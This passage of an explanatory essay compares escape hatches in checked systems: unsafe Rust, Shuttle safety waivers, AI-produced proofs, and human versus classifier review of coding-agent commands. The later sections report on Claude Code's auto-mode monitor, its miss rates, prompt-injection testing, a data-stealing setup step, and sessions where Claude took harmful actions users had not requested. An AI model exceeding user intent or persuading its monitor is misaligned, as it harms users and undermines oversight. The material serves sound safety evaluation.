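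The most recent of the three counts is the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*, which covers about 127,000 crates as of May 2024. It found that 19.11% of them used the `unsafe` keyword and 34.35% directly called another crate that used it. The second figure includes only direct calls, so it is not comparable with the 73% above.

| What was counted | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
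| Crates that use `unsafe` | September 2018 | 29.4% | Evans and colleagues |
| Crates that use `unsafe` | January 2020 | 23.6% | Astrauskas and colleagues |
| Crates that use `unsafe` | May 2024 | 19.11% | Rust Foundation |
| Most downloaded crates that use `unsafe` | September 2018 | 52.5% | Evans and colleagues |
| Functions marked `unsafe` | January 2020 | 7.5% | Astrauskas and colleagues |
| Crates that call directly into one that uses `unsafe` | May 2024 | 34.35% | Rust Foundation |
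| Crates with a function that may reach unsafe code | September 2018 | 46% to 55% | Evans and colleagues |
| Crates with unsafe code in themselves or a dependency | September 2018 | 73% | Evans and colleagues |

### A falling share and a rising number

The share of crates that use `unsafe` fell by about a third between the first count and the last, but the number of such crates rose from about 4,400 to 24,362 because the repository grew quickly. The three teams used different tools and left out different crates, though that is unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

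Astrauskas and colleagues suggest two reasons for the early part of the fall. Many of the newer crates may be applications, which can use existing libraries and don't need unsafe code. Rust programmers had also organised efforts to remove unsafe code, such as the Rust Safety Dance project.

The first explanation fits another of the 2018 study's results. Evans and colleagues rechecked the most downloaded crates after ten months and found that 82% had exactly the same number of unsafe blocks, 10% had more, and 8% had fewer. Ten months is a short time, but the established crates mostly kept their exceptions over that period. The overall share can fall without anyone removing an exception, as long as enough new code has none.

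For a reviewer, the number of exceptions matters more than their share of the code. If a team reviews every exception by hand, five times as many exceptions means about five times as much work, even if the checked code has grown faster.

### Exceptions without a mark

In TypeScript and Python, a simple search for exceptions is much less reliable. TypeScript's compiler can give a value the type `any` without anyone writing the word. If a project turns on `noImplicitAny`, its programmers may write `any` wherever the compiler used to infer it. The search then finds more exceptions, although the compiler checks just as much code as before.

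A count can also be too low. If a popular library declares that a function returns `any`, that single `any` can introduce unchecked values into every program that calls the function. Similarly, one `@ts-ignore` comment can hide several errors on the next line.

In Python, the exception is often a missing type annotation. By default, the type checker mypy skips the body of a function with no annotations, so there is no keyword to search for. The share of functions with annotations is a better measure, but a programmer can annotate a value as `Any`, which counts as an annotation and switches off most checks on that value. A trend in any of these counts is weak evidence of how much code goes unchecked. A type checker can measure this better because it identifies which expressions have an unknown type, wherever that type came from.

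### Why programmers use unsafe code

Evans and colleagues posted a survey on Reddit's Rust forum, and 20 people replied. Respondents could choose more than one reason for using unsafe code:

- better performance: 11 people
- safe Rust was too restrictive: 8
- the safe alternative was too long or complicated: 5
- the code would not compile otherwise: 2
- unsafe code was faster to write: 1

Some volunteers also mentioned specialised hardware, basic data structures and code in other languages. The survey had only 20 volunteers, so it can't establish how common each reason is.

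The code suggests a different order. Astrauskas and colleagues found that working with other languages was by far the most common purpose. To find speed optimisations, they searched for functions with "unchecked" in their names, which by convention skip a run-time check. Calls to these functions made up 5.9% of the unsafe calls in unsafe blocks, and only 4.3% of crates used them. One crate, which connects Rust programs to the X Window System, made 4,852 of these calls.

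Both results can be right. A survey gives every programmer equal weight, but one programmer who generates a Rust interface to a large C library can add thousands of unsafe functions.

The results also depend on whether researchers count function declarations or function calls. The Rust Foundation reports that most uses of `unsafe` are calls to code in languages such as C and C++, but gives no percentage. In the 2018 data, 65% of calls to unsafe functions went to functions written in Rust and 22.5% to functions written in C. Nearly half of the calls to Rust functions went to the language's core library, many of them for raw pointers or special processor instructions.

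The reason for an exception affects how long it is likely to last. A better compiler might make some of the speed optimisations unnecessary, but it could not check a call into a C library. That exception will remain until someone rewrites the library in Rust, and the new version may need unsafe code of its own.

### The Space Shuttle's waivers

A Rust programmer can add an unsafe block without asking anyone, but NASA's managers had to approve each exception, or waiver, on the Space Shuttle. The agency still accumulated thousands of them. These waivers covered hardware and procedures, not software approved under DO-178C, so they don't show how many faults avionics software has. They are better evidence of how an organisation behaves when it can either fix a shortfall or sign a document accepting it.

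*NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) explains that when a component did not meet its requirements, engineers could either redesign it or seek a waiver. To get a waiver, they had to analyse the danger and write a case that would convince managers to accept the risk. Several safety groups found that NASA was more likely to waive a requirement than to fix the problem, and that many waivers became permanent.

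After the shuttle Challenger broke apart during launch in 1986, killing its crew, NASA purged its list of waivers. But a 1988 committee report on NASA's risk management criticised how it decided which waivers to grant. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) quotes the report's main findings. The decisions were "subjective", and NASA had few formal or consistent criteria for approving or rejecting a waiver. Managers relied almost entirely on the written case for keeping a design. These cases seemed biased towards proving that the design was safe, and sometimes did not account for significant evidence that it was not. The committee found no independent, detailed analysis of them.

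An engine malfunction nearly caused a disaster during a 1999 launch of the shuttle Columbia. The team that investigated the programme afterwards concluded that the large number of waivers and the way NASA approved them kept managers from seeing the risks they were accepting.

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth in 2003, killing its crew, after foam from the fuel tank hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77%). More than 36% of those waivers, or over 1,160, had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

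Some of these waivers were unavoidable, because NASA granted one whenever it could not redesign or replace a critical component. If most critical parts can't meet a requirement, the list of exceptions will be long however careful the managers are. The lack of review is harder to excuse, because a component that was impossible to replace in 1990 may have been replaceable in 2000, and a risk that seemed remote may have looked different after another decade of flights.

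### Why the Shuttle counts differ

According to Kelly, the newspaper *Florida Today* found in 2003 that Columbia had launched with twice as many waivers for critical systems as Challenger had in 1986. The article gives a figure of 1,672 but doesn't make clear which launch it is for. If it is for Challenger, Columbia's total would be about 3,300, close to the board's 3,233. If it is for Columbia, the newspaper must have counted a narrower set of waivers than the board did.

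The article also reports that NASA cut its waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500 in the two years after the accident. The nearly 6,000 waivers covered every known violation of an engineering or safety requirement, while the board's figure covers only the most critical items. One type of problem could lead to hundreds of separate waivers, so counting waivers can give a much larger number than counting types of problem.

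The article's opening exaggerates the improvement in safety by describing the result as 90% fewer known problems. Reviewers had found thousands of waivers for parts that no longer flew, systems that NASA had already redesigned and procedures that no longer applied. They also found duplicates, and NASA deleted all these entries without changing the shuttle.

The purge was still useful. Wayne Hale, the programme's deputy manager, said that clearing out the clutter would keep managers focused on the real problems in the remaining waivers. A list of 500 is short enough for people to review, though the article doesn't say how many involved the most critical systems.

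The purge of waivers after Challenger had not lasted. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 dated from that time, and at least five independent groups, including the Challenger investigators, had criticised NASA for failing to reform the system. A single clean-up does not stop people from granting new exceptions or forgetting the ones that remain.

### How foam strikes became routine

*Normalisation of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people come to accept a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad has happened yet. Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. NASA came to accept foam strikes in a similar way before the loss of Columbia.

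Foam had hit shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to think of the damage as a maintenance problem. Two missions before Columbia's last flight, a piece hit one of the booster rockets. At the review before the next mission, managers justified flying by repeating earlier assessments, and nobody asked why the foam had come loose. The review before Columbia's last flight did not discuss the incident. After foam hit Columbia, the head of the mission's management team looked up the earlier justification and called it "lousy" in an email.

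The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that NASA's problem database included a foam strike only if someone had declared it an anomaly. As strikes came to seem normal, people had less reason to record them, so the database understated how often they happened. A list of exceptions can therefore be short because people have stopped treating some cases as exceptions.

The burden of proof had also shifted. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing to assess the damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. With a sound checker, the burden is instead on whoever claims that the system is safe.

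The board contrasted NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for preventing submarines from flooding. The Navy began the programme in 1963, two months after it lost the submarine Thresher. SUBSAFE grants very few waivers. A manager who wants to change a requirement needs approval from both the organisation responsible for the technical rules and the one that verifies compliance, and neither has to meet the manager's budget or schedule. At NASA, the people who approved waivers also had to keep the shuttle flying on time.

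Submarines and spacecraft differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of independent approval. The board also described SUBSAFE's requirements as clear and achievable, and such requirements reduce the need for waivers. NASA's requirements were clear but easier to waive.

### Expiry dates, bans and redesign

An expiry date would have forced someone to look at the Shuttle waivers again, though not necessarily carefully, since a busy manager can renew a waiver as easily as ignore it. A user can likewise grant a coding agent a standing permission and never review it.

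Software can sometimes detect that an exception is no longer necessary. For example, TypeScript reports an unused `@ts-expect-error` comment, and Rust's compiler warns when an unsafe block contains no unsafe operation. But the compiler doesn't warn about an unsafe function that contains no unsafe operation, because the programmer may have marked it unsafe to impose a condition on callers.

Astrauskas and colleagues found that 36.1% of functions marked unsafe contained only safe code. The ten crates with the most such functions all held automatically generated code for microcontrollers. In a small random sample from other crates, a few functions had documented conditions that callers must meet, but others seemed to be marked unsafe mainly for historical reasons. Some of these markings are probably unnecessary, but a person must work out whether callers still need the warning before a marking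 can be safely removed.

A ban is simpler if people can do without the exception. Mathlib accepts no unfinished proofs, and contributors can usually wait until a proof is ready. A company that needs to control a device or call a C library may not have that option. People can also get around a ban. Evans and colleagues found a crate that turned on a compiler setting against unsafe code, then overrode it for individual functions. They also cite a study of Java, a safe language whose runtime has a back door for fast, low-level operations. A quarter of the Java code in that study depended on the back door.

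Even a ban that everyone obeys may only move the exceptions elsewhere. A team can keep unsafe code out of its own crate by moving it into a library or using someone else's. This can still be an improvement, because one well-tested library is easier to review than the same operation written a hundred times. Astrauskas and colleagues found that only 7% of crates had unsafe code that followed a raw pointer. They suggest this is partly because the standard library already provides linked lists and shared pointers, which would otherwise require such code.

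Programmers can also redesign their code to avoid the exception. For example, they can store a graph's nodes in a list and refer to each by its position, instead of using raw pointers. The compiler accepts this without `unsafe`, but it can't check whether a position is valid. The redesign prevents memory corruption, but a wrong position may still stop the program at runtime or lead it to the wrong node.

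Hardware is much more expensive to redesign. In 2000, NASA proposed safety upgrades to the Shuttle, including better tyres, engine monitoring and cockpit equipment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had rejected or postponed all but a few of them for lack of money. A waiver costs much less than a new component, so an organisation under financial pressure is likely to keep choosing waivers.

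### Whether cheap proof reduces the need for exceptions

If people use exceptions because proofs take too long, faster proofs should make exceptions less common. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a partial test of this, a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

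The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test uses a small program that passes an input to the library and checks for a crash. According to the Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB could make the program fail.

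EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs. Each proof establishes that a program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Nobody could read proofs of that length, but Rocq checks them, so people need to read only the statements.

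The project is strong evidence that much of the world's unproved software was unproved because proving it took too much work. Rice's theorem still rules out a checker that can decide every case, but these libraries could evidently be proved, at least for this property. The total of 123 includes only successes, so it does not by itself show what proportion of libraries Claude could prove.

Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parsing library. Before the project, some of the unproved code was sound and some had serious faults, but nothing marked which was which. Trying to write proofs helped to separate them, whereas a Shuttle waiver only recorded that someone had accepted the risk.

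The number of escape hatches may change less than the number of missing proofs. A Rust program that calls libexpat must still do so in an unsafe block, because Rust's compiler can't read a Rocq proof. The proof also covers only how the test program uses the library. Another program might call its functions in a different order or pass it an invalid pointer. Until someone proves that each caller meets the library's conditions, programmers have to ensure this themselves.

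The proofs also assume a model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, so that model is part of the trusted base. The proofs apply to the instructions compiled for that processor, so they don't directly cover the versions that run on most laptops and phones.

OSS-Fuzz made the task easier by providing something to prove. Nearly everyone agrees that a library should not crash, and the existing tests specified how to run it. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard, but most software has no document describing what it should do.

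Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specifying what to prove and modelling the system accurately. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but the libraries in Anthropic's project fit their argument. Easier proving can remove exceptions that exist because nobody had time to write a proof. It helps much less when nobody has stated the requirement precisely or when the evidence lies outside the program.

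Tolmach and Klaus also write that, because of AI, their company is attempting verification projects that would have been infeasible a few years ago. If other organisations do the same, they will require proofs for larger systems and harder properties. The number of cases without a proof could then stay the same or rise, although each proof takes far less work than before.

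## Do human reviewers catch the bad exceptions?

A long list of exceptions would be less worrying if reviewers reliably rejected the bad ones. Studies of how programmers review unsafe Rust mostly rely on what programmers report, which shows their habits but not how many mistakes they miss. To measure that, researchers have to plant an exception they know is bad and see whether the reviewer rejects it. Anthropic did this in 2026 with the permission prompts in its coding tool, and the testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

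### How Rust programmers describe their reviews

For *I wouldn't want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker* (2023), Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced Rust programmers, most of whom had contributed unsafe code to open-source projects. Eighteen said they examine unsafe code more thoroughly than other code. Twelve stressed checking every condition the code relies on, and eight said they check that safety comments exist and are correct. One said their team knew it should pay more attention to unsafe code but didn't do it very well.

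Twelve of the programmers were at least somewhat confident in their reviews, though most of them knew they might miss bugs. Ten wrongly believed that `unsafe` turns off some or all of the compiler's checks. This could affect their reviews, because someone who thinks unsafe code can't be checked may not try a tool such as Miri. Six gave examples of security-relevant bugs in unsafe code that were found only after release, although most were minor. Another bug went unnoticed for one to two years, until a new compiler version exposed it.

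McCormack, Dougan and colleagues (2024), in *A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust for Interoperation*, interviewed 19 programmers and surveyed another 160. They found that programmers rarely review the unsafe code they get from other people:

| Survey question | Always or most of the time | Sometimes or never |
|---|---|---|
| How often do you audit your dependencies' use of unsafe code? (160 people) | 6% | 88% |
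| The same question, for people who had used auditing tools (81) | 10% | 80% |
| How often do you run your tests in Miri? (98 people who had used it) | 38% | 56% |
| How often do you look up an unsafe function's requirements before using it? (152 people who had used one) | 85% | 8% |

The earlier interviews help explain the first row. Sixteen of the 26 programmers chose libraries by signs of reputation, such as the number of downloads, and eight mostly added libraries without checking them. Much of a typical program's unsafe code is in its dependencies, so these programmers reviewed only a small part of the unsafe code they relied on.

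Programmers often justified their own unsafe code informally. One of McCormack and colleagues' interviewees didn't check that some text was valid, because it came from Python and they thought Python always supplied valid text. Another relied on having done the same thing in C++. A third worked on a compiler that generates machine code while a program runs, and the team had dismissed Miri because it can't run such code. After someone discovered a vulnerability, the team ran Miri on the tests it could handle and found it would have caught the bug earlier.

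Neither study tested whether the programmers' reasoning was correct. People may forget what they did or describe themselves as more careful than they are, and volunteers for a study of unsafe code are probably more interested in it than most programmers. McCormack and colleagues regard their results as a best case. Programmers' admissions that they rarely audit their dependencies are more credible than their claims to be careful, since they have little reason to exaggerate their neglect.

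Project records avoid some of these problems. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (Imtiaz and Williams, 2022) examined the ten latest updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each of four public repositories, including Rust's. It found that 52.5% of updates were only partially reviewed, and that only 9% of packages had every update fully reviewed. These figures don't show whether the reviewers would have noticed a mistake.

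### Bugs that remained in published code

Another approach is to look for bugs that reviewers missed. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had AI agents audit 19 widely used Rust crates, most of which provide a safe interface to a C or C++ library. The agents found 213 bugs that cause undefined behaviour, and safe code alone can trigger 191 of them.

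One bug was in `ssh2`, a crate for connecting securely to other computers. One of its functions returns the login methods a server accepts, as text in memory that the underlying C library frees the next time the program calls the function. A program that calls the function twice and then prints the first result reads freed memory, even though the program contains no unsafe code. To catch this, a reviewer would have to know when the C library frees the memory. Such rules are often found only in a library's documentation or are implicit in its code, so a reviewer who reads only the Rust wrapper can easily miss the problem.

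Momeu and Sen reported 78 of their findings, which included faults other than undefined behaviour. Maintainers had fixed 24 and rejected none, and the rest were still open. The number of undefined-behaviour bugs ranged from none in `mio`, which has 1.3 billion downloads, to 45 in `v8`, which connects Rust to the V8 JavaScript engine.

These results show that many mistakes survive in popular code, but they don't give reviewers' success rate. Nobody knows how many other bugs reviewers removed before publication, or how carefully anyone read the faulty lines. Most of the bugs appear only if a program uses the library in an unusual way, so an attacker may not be able to exploit them.

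### Shared audits

Reviewing every library separately would duplicate a lot of work. When Mozilla wrote the guide to its auditing tool, cargo-vet, the Firefox browser used 406 outside crates, the Rust compiler 357, and a program called wasmtime 310. All three used 107 of the same crates. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* explains how projects can share the work:

1. A reviewer inspects a version of a crate and certifies that it meets a stated standard.
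2. Cargo-vet stores the record with the project's own code, and other projects can import it if they trust that organisation.
3. When a programmer adds or updates a crate, cargo-vet rejects the change unless a trusted record covers the new version.
4. If a record covers an earlier version, the reviewer needs to read only the differences.

Cargo-vet has its own escape hatch. When a project starts using cargo-vet, the tool automatically exempts every crate the project already depends on, so the first check succeeds before anyone has audited anything. Mozilla advises projects to shrink this list over time. Programmers can also exempt a new crate instead of auditing it, although the tool's guide warns that this often undermines the tool's value.

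Reading only the differences between versions has a weakness too, because a harmless-looking change can break unsafe code elsewhere in the crate, as `skip` did in the sensor example. Chromium's *unsafe Rust Guidelines*, an older policy of the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, acknowledged this problem but called it unrealistic to re-audit every unsafe block at each update.

Audits certify different things under different standards. Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* include "safe-to-deploy", which certifies that a crate will not introduce a serious vulnerability into software that handles untrusted input. The auditor does not have to check the logic of the whole crate. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) announced that the company would publish its own audits, which use a more detailed scale, from 0 for a crate with no unsafe code to 4 for a very high risk of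 undefined behaviour. At levels 1 and 2, a separate label marks audits done by two experts in unsafe Rust. On Fuchsia, a Google operating system, only designated reviewers may grade crates that contain unsafe code. Using a crate above level 2 requires a written reason.

Strict review takes a lot of time, and Chromium has relaxed its rules. The older policy required a specialist to approve all unsafe code and a cargo-vet audit for every outside crate. In a newer checklist, Chromium still asks a reviewer to look at each unsafe block, but says that spending "more than a minute or two" on one is not a goal. Reviewers don't have to record why a block is safe, and can do a lighter review if the project already trusts the crate's authors. Chromium now describes its support for cargo-vet as "somewhat obsolete".

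An audit record also doesn't guarantee that the auditor was independent. In one of Mozilla's records, the main author of a crate certified all of their own releases over nearly seven years. The author explained that they had written most of the crate and that Mozilla's developers had reviewed the rest. Readers can at least see this and decide whether to rely on the record.

Few programmers seem to use shared audits. In McCormack and colleagues' survey, 81 people had used auditing tools, and only 7% of them (about six) had tried cargo-vet.

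### The permission-prompt experiment

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which uses the AI model Claude to edit files and run commands for a programmer. In manual mode, it asks the user before running a command, unless the user has already allowed commands of that kind. In auto mode, a classifier, also an AI model, decides whether to allow the command. Unlike a sound checker, the classifier can mistakenly approve a harmful command.

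Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not that it was about permission prompts. They worked in a test environment created for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

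The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
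| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a person and auto mode both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

The testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that it blocked. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

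Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change. The drop would fit people getting used to clicking "approve", but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have worked differently from the start, so habit may not explain the whole drop.

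The experiment compares only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100% but been useless. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives some evidence of how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of a separate set of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

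### Why a high approval rate can mislead

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the figure alone doesn't establish it, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer should approve them too.

Suppose Claude Code asks two users to approve the same 10,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous. One user reads every command and rejects all 20, along with 280 harmless ones that are poor ways to do the job. The other rejects 300 at random without reading any. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the second would on average stop fewer than one dangerous command. Telling these users apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, and the experiment provided that information.

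Users are much more critical when Claude presents a plan for a whole task, and reject 39% of plans. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they have found a danger. Users who ask for a plan may also be more interested in reviewing the work.

The approval rate also leaves out commands that never produce a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that automatically allowed some commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for tools such as Python that can do almost anything a command can. Permission checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions. A user with a standing permission for Python never sees a prompt for a dangerous Python script, and the permission can go unreviewed for years, as many Shuttle waivers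 did. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, but they apply again when the user returns to manual mode.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm Claude had done and whether the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, Claude had taken a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose the mode and may have used manual mode for different work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

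Auto mode still leaves some decisions to the user. When the classifier blocks a command, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three commands in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the session if no user is available. The experiment did not test how people review commands after repeated blocks. They might be more careful, or they might assume that the classifier was blocking too much and approve everything.

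### How much weight the experiment can bear

With more than a thousand testers, chance is unlikely to have moved the refusal rate by more than about two percentage points. A bigger uncertainty is whether people would behave the same way at work. The testers weren't using their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. They would probably have been more careful with a command that could delete their own files. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

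Anthropic was also testing its own product and does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If it took them from the categories its classifier is designed to block, the experiment would exaggerate the classifier's advantage. But that choice would not explain why the testers approved so many commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested auto mode with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of these it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode.

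The programmer Simon Willison is more cautious. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people can't be expected to safely approve a constant stream of actions. But he points out that auto mode would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. In his example, the instructions for running a program's tests include a step where the agent first downloads some files with a particular tool. The tool steals the user's data, but the command looks like ordinary preparation. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

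Anthropic's claim covers only the average user. In its earlier article, Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every action. It still recommends that people review changes to important infrastructure themselves. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on frequent, routine approvals, but it doesn't show how well a careful reviewer could do with fewer cases and more time.

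### When people review more carefully

People seem to review better when they have fewer decisions to make. The fall from 17% to 5% over a session is consistent with this, and some of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' interviewees became annoyed or less attentive when a project used unsafe code often. The total number of prompts has to fall. If a system removed only the dangerous prompts it could recognise, users would see more harmless ones before the next dangerous one and might be less likely to notice it.

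Reviewers also seem to do better when each decision covers a meaningful piece of work. Users can see from a plan what the agent is trying to achieve and compare that with what they want. A single command may make little sense without the steps around it. However, a larger piece of work is not always easier to review. One interviewee in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study admitted to getting lazy when reviewing large batches of unsafe code. Approving a plan also doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

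Reviewers need some independence from whoever wants the exception. Anthropic's classifier sees the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, because Claude might persuade it that a harmful command was safe. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the classifier did worse on a test of actions that users had not authorised. Shuttle managers decided whether to grant waivers mainly from the written case for granting them.

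A second reviewer adds little if both miss the same things. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only six commands that auto mode had missed. Momeu and Sen got a better result by combining two AI models. In repeated audits of one crate, with full instructions, one model found 25 faults that were not already public and the other found 26. Both models found 18 of these, so together they found 33, about a quarter more than the better model alone.

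Those audits also showed that it helps to tell a reviewer what to look for. Without instructions to check the conditions that unsafe functions place on their callers, neither model found any faults in them that were not already public. Chromium's checklist, by contrast, deliberately lets reviewers decide most of what to look for.

The evidence that expertise helps is weaker, because none of these studies gave experts and other reviewers the same exceptions. *RustConf 24/Audit Rust dependencies* contains Legoktm's notes from a 2024 discussion among people who audit Rust code. Someone from SecureDrop, a small team, said they just look for a comment that makes logical sense. Reviewers at Google read Microsoft's documentation to check how a crate used Windows, which took time as well as knowledge, and they found a bug in the networking crate `socket2` that way.

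Reviewers may also need knowledge that has little to do with Rust. A reviewer of `ssh2` has to understand the underlying C library, and participants in the discussion noted that the experts in cryptography and in unsafe Rust are often different people. Even the right expert can make mistakes. One person interviewed by Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a fault in unsafe code written by a former coworker, whom the interviewee described as "basically an expert at writing unsafe".

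## Do failures come through the exceptions or through the checked part?

Reviewers miss many bad exceptions, but how much that matters depends on how many failures come through exceptions. If a checker is sound, then by definition every failure of the property it guarantees comes from an escape hatch or from the trusted base. The open questions are how failures divide between the two and whether real checkers are as sound as their designers intend.

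A failure counts against a checker only if it violates a property the checker guarantees. In *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (2020), Qin, Chen and colleagues examined 59 bugs in which Rust programs got stuck, mostly because threads were waiting for each other. All 59 were in safe code. They don't count against Rust's compiler, because it guarantees memory safety but not that a program will keep running.

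### Where Rust's memory bugs begin

Qin and colleagues also examined 70 memory-safety bugs from five large Rust projects, five libraries and two public databases of vulnerabilities. They treated the code that programmers changed to fix each bug as its cause, and separately recorded where the symptom appeared.

| Cause | Symptom | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code | Unsafe code | 23 |
| Safe code | Unsafe code | 31 |
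| Unsafe code | Safe code | 15 |
| Safe code | Safe code | 1 |

Of the 70 bugs, 69 involved an escape hatch. The one confined to safe code dates from version 0.3 of Rust, years before the first stable release, and the compiler now rejects the faulty pattern.

However, in 31 of those the mistake was in safe code. In 17 of the 21 buffer overflows, safe code miscalculated a size or position, and unsafe code then used it to reach outside a block of memory. Most bugs that used freed memory were similar. In one, a function for signing data created a temporary object and passed its address to a C library in an unsafe block. The object had gone out of scope a few lines earlier, so Rust had already freed it before the call. The programmers fixed the bug by keeping the object in a variable until the call had finished, without changing the unsafe block.

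An auditor who read only the unsafe code would therefore have seen the faulty lines for 38 of the 70 bugs. For another 31, the auditor would have seen code that works if its inputs are right, as in the earlier sensor-readings example.

Another 15 bugs began in unsafe code, which left something in a bad state, and surfaced in safe code. In four of them, unsafe code allocated a block of memory without initializing it, and safe code later read whatever was there.

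The study is from 2020 and covers only bugs that people found and reported. Programmers also tend to look in unsafe code first when they investigate memory errors, which could make it seem more to blame, but that bias can't easily account for a result of 69 to 1.

### Rust in Android and Linux

Google's Android team has published figures on how often Rust's exceptions lead to vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in the operating system's roughly 5 million lines of Rust. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

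The Rust figure is imprecise because it rests on a single bug, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the code had been expected to contain six such bugs, the team would probably have found more than one, and even six would be little more than one per million lines. A bigger problem is that the C and C++ figure comes from historical data, while much of the Rust code is only a few years old, so people have had less time to find its faults. The number they find also depends on how hard they look, as Momeu and Sen's audit of popular crates showed.

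About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as the C and C++ code, they would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep doesn't know for certain why the team has found so few. One likely reason is that most of the compiler's checks still apply inside an unsafe block. Another is that safe interfaces let programmers reason about each piece of unsafe code separately. Vander Stoep also credits the extra scrutiny that unsafe blocks receive.

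The one bug was in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads AVIF images. The code could run past the end of a block of memory. The team fixed it before any public release, but still gave it a public vulnerability identifier, CVE-2025-48530, so that the fix would get high priority.

An attacker could not have exploited the bug on a device with Scudo, Android's default memory allocator. Scudo puts guard pages, which no program may touch, around some blocks of memory. Code that ran past the end of such a block would hit a guard page and crash instead of silently corrupting other data. This defence works whether or not anyone has reviewed the unsafe code. But Google has not yet made Scudo mandatory for manufacturers, and the crash reports did not clearly identify the overflow, which slowed the team's response.

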